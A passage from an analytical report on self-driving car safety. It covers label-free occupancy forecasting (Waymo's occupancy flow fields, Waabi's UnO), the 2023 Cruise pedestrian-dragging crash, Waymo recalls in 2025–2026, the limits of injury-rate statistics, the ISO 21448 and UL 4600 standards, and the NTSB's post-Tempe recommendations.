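Some developers have tried to predict which parts of the road will be occupied without first dividing the scene into objects. *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a paper from Waymo, points out that ordinary path prediction covers only road users that the software has already detected and tracked. The paper's method divides the road into a grid and predicts which cells will be occupied and how whatever occupies them will move. It also predicts "speculative" road users, who may emerge from places the sensors can't see.

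That method still starts from known kinds of road user. *UnO* (Agro, Sykora and colleagues, 2024) removes the labels altogether. The paper comes from Waabi, a self-driving truck developer founded by co-author Raquel Urtasun, ATG's former chief scientist. UnO learns from raw lidar recordings in four steps.

1. Each returning laser pulse shows that the space between the sensor and the point it hit was empty. The method treats the next 10 centimetres behind that point as filled.
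2. A neural network receives five past lidar sweeps, taken 0.6 seconds apart, and turns them into a map of the scene from above.
3. The network answers queries. Given a position and a future time, it returns the probability that something will be there.
4. Training compares the answers with later sweeps from the same recording, using equal numbers of filled and empty points.

If f(q) is the probability that the network gives for query q, and N is the total number of queries, training minimises:

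loss = −(1/N) × [ Σ over filled points of log f(q) + Σ over empty points of log(1 − f(q)) ]

Confident wrong forecasts add the most to the sum. If a point turns out to be filled, a forecast of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a forecast of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore discourages the network from giving a very low probability to a movement that sometimes happens.

This procedure doesn't use an object's class, so the software has no label to change and no history to throw away. In Tempe, lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact. Five sweeps cover 2.4 seconds, so all five would have included her by 2.8 seconds before impact, and she would have moved about 4 metres sideways between the first and the last. ATG's car had until 2.2 seconds before impact to start braking within its limits.

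UnO performed well for a research method. On one large set of recordings, its average relative error in predicting how far future laser pulses would travel was 8.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for the best earlier method. Agro and colleagues also set every method to a precision of 70 per cent and compared recall inside the outlines of labelled objects. UnO had the highest recall for almost every class, with large gains for strollers, bicyclists and motorcyclists.

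A precision of 70 per cent means that 30 per cent of the space the method marked as filled lay outside any labelled object. Some of that space may have held real things that nobody had labelled, such as walls or bushes. How often a car would brake for nothing depends on where the errors fall and how the planner responds to them, so it cannot be read from this figure alone.

The recall test also covered an 80-metre square centred on the car, which extends 40 metres straight ahead. ATG's car needed 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. The published recall therefore covers distances at which the Tempe car would already have been slightly too close to stop in time, and lidar returns get sparser further out.

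Removing labels doesn't remove every assumption about goals, either. Agro and colleagues observe that the network seems to learn the layout of the road without a map. It could also learn that things in a left lane nearly always travel along it. This would be a weaker version of ATG's assumption, because a crossing would be improbable but not impossible, and sideways movement could still change the forecast. How quickly the forecast changed would depend on how many crossings the training recordings contain.

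### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate the car's software. Exponent's partly redacted analysis is in a document that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher whose work on test operators came up earlier, independently reviewed the same material and combined its several timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

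At 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction in a crosswalk, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Time from impact (seconds) | Event | What the Cruise software inferred |
|---|---|---|
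| −7.7 | She has just entered the crosswalk | She will cross the car's lane and be clear before it arrives |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Her path and the Nissan's could meet, but it does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Neither will enter the car's path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane | Its labels and tracking for her are intermittent |
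| −0.25 | The car is almost upon her | Something occupies the space ahead, so it brakes and steers |
| 0 | The front of the car hits her at 18.6 mph | The impact was on the side |
| 1.83 | The car moves off after a very brief stop | It has not yet reached a suitable place to stop |
| 5.8 | Her body is hindering a wheel | The car has a malfunction and must stop |

Unlike ATG's software, Cruise's correctly classified her as a pedestrian from 38 seconds before impact until after the Nissan hit her, and it predicted that she would cross even though she was disobeying the signal. But she was in a marked crosswalk, so the crash doesn't show how Cruise's software predicted midblock crossings.

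Cruise's car also responded sensibly when it couldn't label the object ahead. The software still detected that something was there and braked in case it was a person. In the same situation, ATG's car had planned to steer around an "other" object. Cruise's car also didn't wait a second to check for a false alarm. In Koopman's timeline, a collision checker predicted the impact 0.41 seconds beforehand, and the car sent its braking command 0.16 seconds later. The command still came far too late, because the pedestrian had already been in the lane for about half a second.

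The assumption most clearly shared with Tempe is that an object is a hazard only if its predicted path meets the car's own. Exponent found that the software had compared the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with its own car's path, but had not considered that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian. The forecasts contained the information needed to detect that danger, but the planning stage did not use it. A careful driver would probably have slowed on seeing someone stranded in front of a moving car in the next lane, even without knowing exactly where she would go.

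Cruise staff called this kind of prediction an "insane hypothetical". That was a fair description of predicting her exact path, since few developers would model a person being thrown from one car in front of another. But the software only had to recognise that something dangerous was about to happen nearby. Koopman lists several signs it could have used, including the pedestrian stopping in a live lane and the Nissan hitting her.

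Exponent doubted that the Cruise car would have avoided the second collision by reacting to the first, but this is hard to reconcile with its own figures. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. Exponent estimated that braking from about that speed takes 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, in which time the car would travel about 5 metres. Even with half a second's delay, it would have stopped more than 10 metres short. Exponent also calculated that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, could have avoided all contact.

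Its conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her is easier to accept. Exponent allowed such a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and 2.9 seconds isn't enough time to react and then brake. An automated system should be able to react sooner, so the comparison is little help in judging whether this one performed as well as it could.

The dragging resembles Tempe in another way. By the time of impact, the car's own body hid all of the woman from the lidar except a raised leg. The software inferred the place of impact from its last tracking data, which put her beside the car instead of in front. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a front impact, but to pull over to the edge of the road after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it drove on.

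ATG's software lost Herzberg's history because her label changed. Exponent ruled out the unstable label as a cause of the Cruise dragging, because Cruise's software treated all non-vehicles alike after a collision. Losing the person's position was enough to cause the dragging, and the tracker lost it because it could not follow someone whom another car had thrown across the road. Fixing a reset rule like ATG's would not have helped, since no rule had erased the history.

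Koopman calls this a "vanishing pedestrian". The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, though it had recently tracked a person in front of it and then hit something. In closed-world terms, the software had no record of anybody under the car and acted as if nobody were there. An open-world rule would have kept her in the model with an unknown position until someone found her. Like the closed-world reading of Tempe, this is an interpretation. Exponent's narrower explanation is that the software wrongly identified the side of impact and that a map error contributed.

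The car had no operator, so the assumption that one would act no longer applied. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car had already begun pulling over without waiting for them. The software that monitors the car for malfunctions finally stopped it after detecting that one wheel was turning differently from the rest. Without that detection, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

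### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recall notices give much less detail than either crash investigation, but some describe what a vehicle did after it detected a problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its fifth-generation software because cars could pass school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still crossing the road.

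NHTSA described the defect as passing a school bus after initially slowing or stopping, so the cars had probably detected the bus and then wrongly decided that they could go. No published document explains how the software made that decision. The case is still relevant to Tempe because the law on school buses accounts for what a driver can't see. Drivers have to wait even when no child is in sight, since one may appear from behind the bus. A car that drives on because it predicts no conflict is assuming that no hidden child will appear, which the law is meant to stop drivers from assuming.

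Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported at least five violations in Austin after Waymo had told the district of a fix. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* noted that the NTSB is also investigating.

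A recall in November 2026 more closely resembles the case of the vanishing pedestrian. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was then involved in a collision. This suggests that the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, but the report doesn't confirm this.

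Other recalls concern the road itself. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explained that on faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow down without stopping. Waymo first responded by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps. These changes keep cars away from floods but don't alter how the software handles water. After the Tempe crash, ATG reduced risk in much the same way by moving to a 25 mph loop.

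The most favourable case for Waymo is also unresolved. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports the company's account that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which would have removed about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. The account suggests that the car detected the child quickly and braked without a deliberate delay, but it doesn't establish whether the car should have been going slower past a parked vehicle near a school. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations.

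### What a low injury rate leaves open

By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which is also reported as "twelve times fewer". The news reports that repeat these figures don't give the mileage or describe the human drivers Waymo used for comparison, and both matter. A fleet that drives mostly in daylight on slow streets would look safer than the average driver even if it drove no better.

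If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that Waymo's software handles ordinary encounters with pedestrians well. But we can't tell from the overall rate which assumptions remain. If human drivers would injure 96 pedestrians over some distance and the fleet injures eight, the rate is the same whether those eight cases are unrelated or all involve people pushing bicycles across the middle of a block, whose movements the software never predicts correctly.

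The school-bus recall is a real example. Waymo's chief safety officer cited the twelvefold figure in the same statement that announced the recall. The cars had a low rate of pedestrian injuries but also a repeated fault around school buses, where traffic rules are meant to protect children. The fault hardly affected the injury rate because a child seldom steps out at the moment a car passes.

Pedestrian deaths are rarer still. US drivers cover a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so the 2024 toll works out to about one pedestrian death per 450 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver could easily cover 100 million miles without killing a pedestrian. Mileage alone is therefore a slow way to find an assumption that fails only when someone crosses in an unusual way, and a software update may add or remove the assumption before the fleet has driven enough miles to reveal it.

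### Standards for finding unknown hazards

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind the Cruise crash, just as ATG's car had reported no sensor failure. Koopman concludes that developers have to look for "functional insufficiencies", weaknesses in a system that is working as its designers intended. Two standards published since the Tempe crash call for this.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives. They must also search for unknown ones by analysing what conditions could trigger a weakness, testing unusual and random combinations, driving on real roads, and monitoring vehicles in service. Finally, they must show that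 the remaining risk meets a target they have set and justified.

Under this scheme, a person walking a bicycle across Mill Avenue may have been an unknown hazardous scenario for ATG, but ATG should have known about the hazard of an object whose label keeps changing. The hazard analysis Ladkin had in mind would probably have covered that case, and ATG could have tested it by feeding an unstable label into the simulations Ranney described.

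Testing for scenarios that nobody has thought of is harder. If a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

highest plausible rate = 3 / n

A developer would need to drive 300 million miles without a serious surprise to show that such surprises occur less than once in 100 million miles. Road testing alone is therefore impractical for the rarest hazards, which is why the standard also calls for analysis.

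UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It sets no pass mark for any particular test. It lists many hazards and design problems that developers must either address in the argument or justify leaving out. It also calls for an independent assessment, and for developers to keep measuring whether the claims hold once vehicles are on the road.

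A useful measurement of prediction would be how often an object turns up somewhere that none of its predicted paths allowed. Software can count these events without knowing what the object was, and since most will end harmlessly, they are far more common than crashes. ATG's software would have produced several in the last four seconds before the Tempe crash. The measurement would miss anything the sensors failed to report, and it would help only if somebody reviewed the results. Both standards leave much of this to the developer, who writes the argument and chooses the targets, and neither is a legal requirement for testing in the United States.

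### Permits and self-assessments

The NTSB (2019) sent government bodies its recommendations in letters dated 11 December, three weeks after adopting the final report. It asked for replies within 90 days, but it can't compel anyone to follow the recommendations.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment report from anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads |
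| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports continually, including whether the safeguards and the monitoring of operators are adequate |
| Arizona | Require an application to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same |

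All of these would have let an outsider question ATG before the crash. An expert reading ATG's plan might well have asked how the company knew that its single operator was watching the road. But California's experience suggests that such measures have limits. When its car dragged the pedestrian, Cruise already held state permits to run cars without a driver and to charge for rides. The permit system was more useful afterwards, because it let the state suspend Cruise's driverless operations 22 days later. California also barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, after the company's cars entered active construction zones.

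Federal action in these cases also came after the event. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Cruise filed several reports on the San Francisco crash. NHTSA can then investigate and oversee a recall. Crash reports help find faults that have already caused injury or damage, whereas the Board wanted a regulator to examine the safeguards beforehand.

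The recommendations follow the Board's view of the cause, so they focus on operators and on reducing the harm from crashes. They include no specific request that a developer list the movements its software cannot predict, or explain what the software does with an object it cannot identify. A company could submit a thorough plan for monitoring its operators and still leave ATG's static rule in place. These questions about the software matter more when a car has no operator, as with the Cruise car, and an expert group reviewing an application could ask them without seeing any code.
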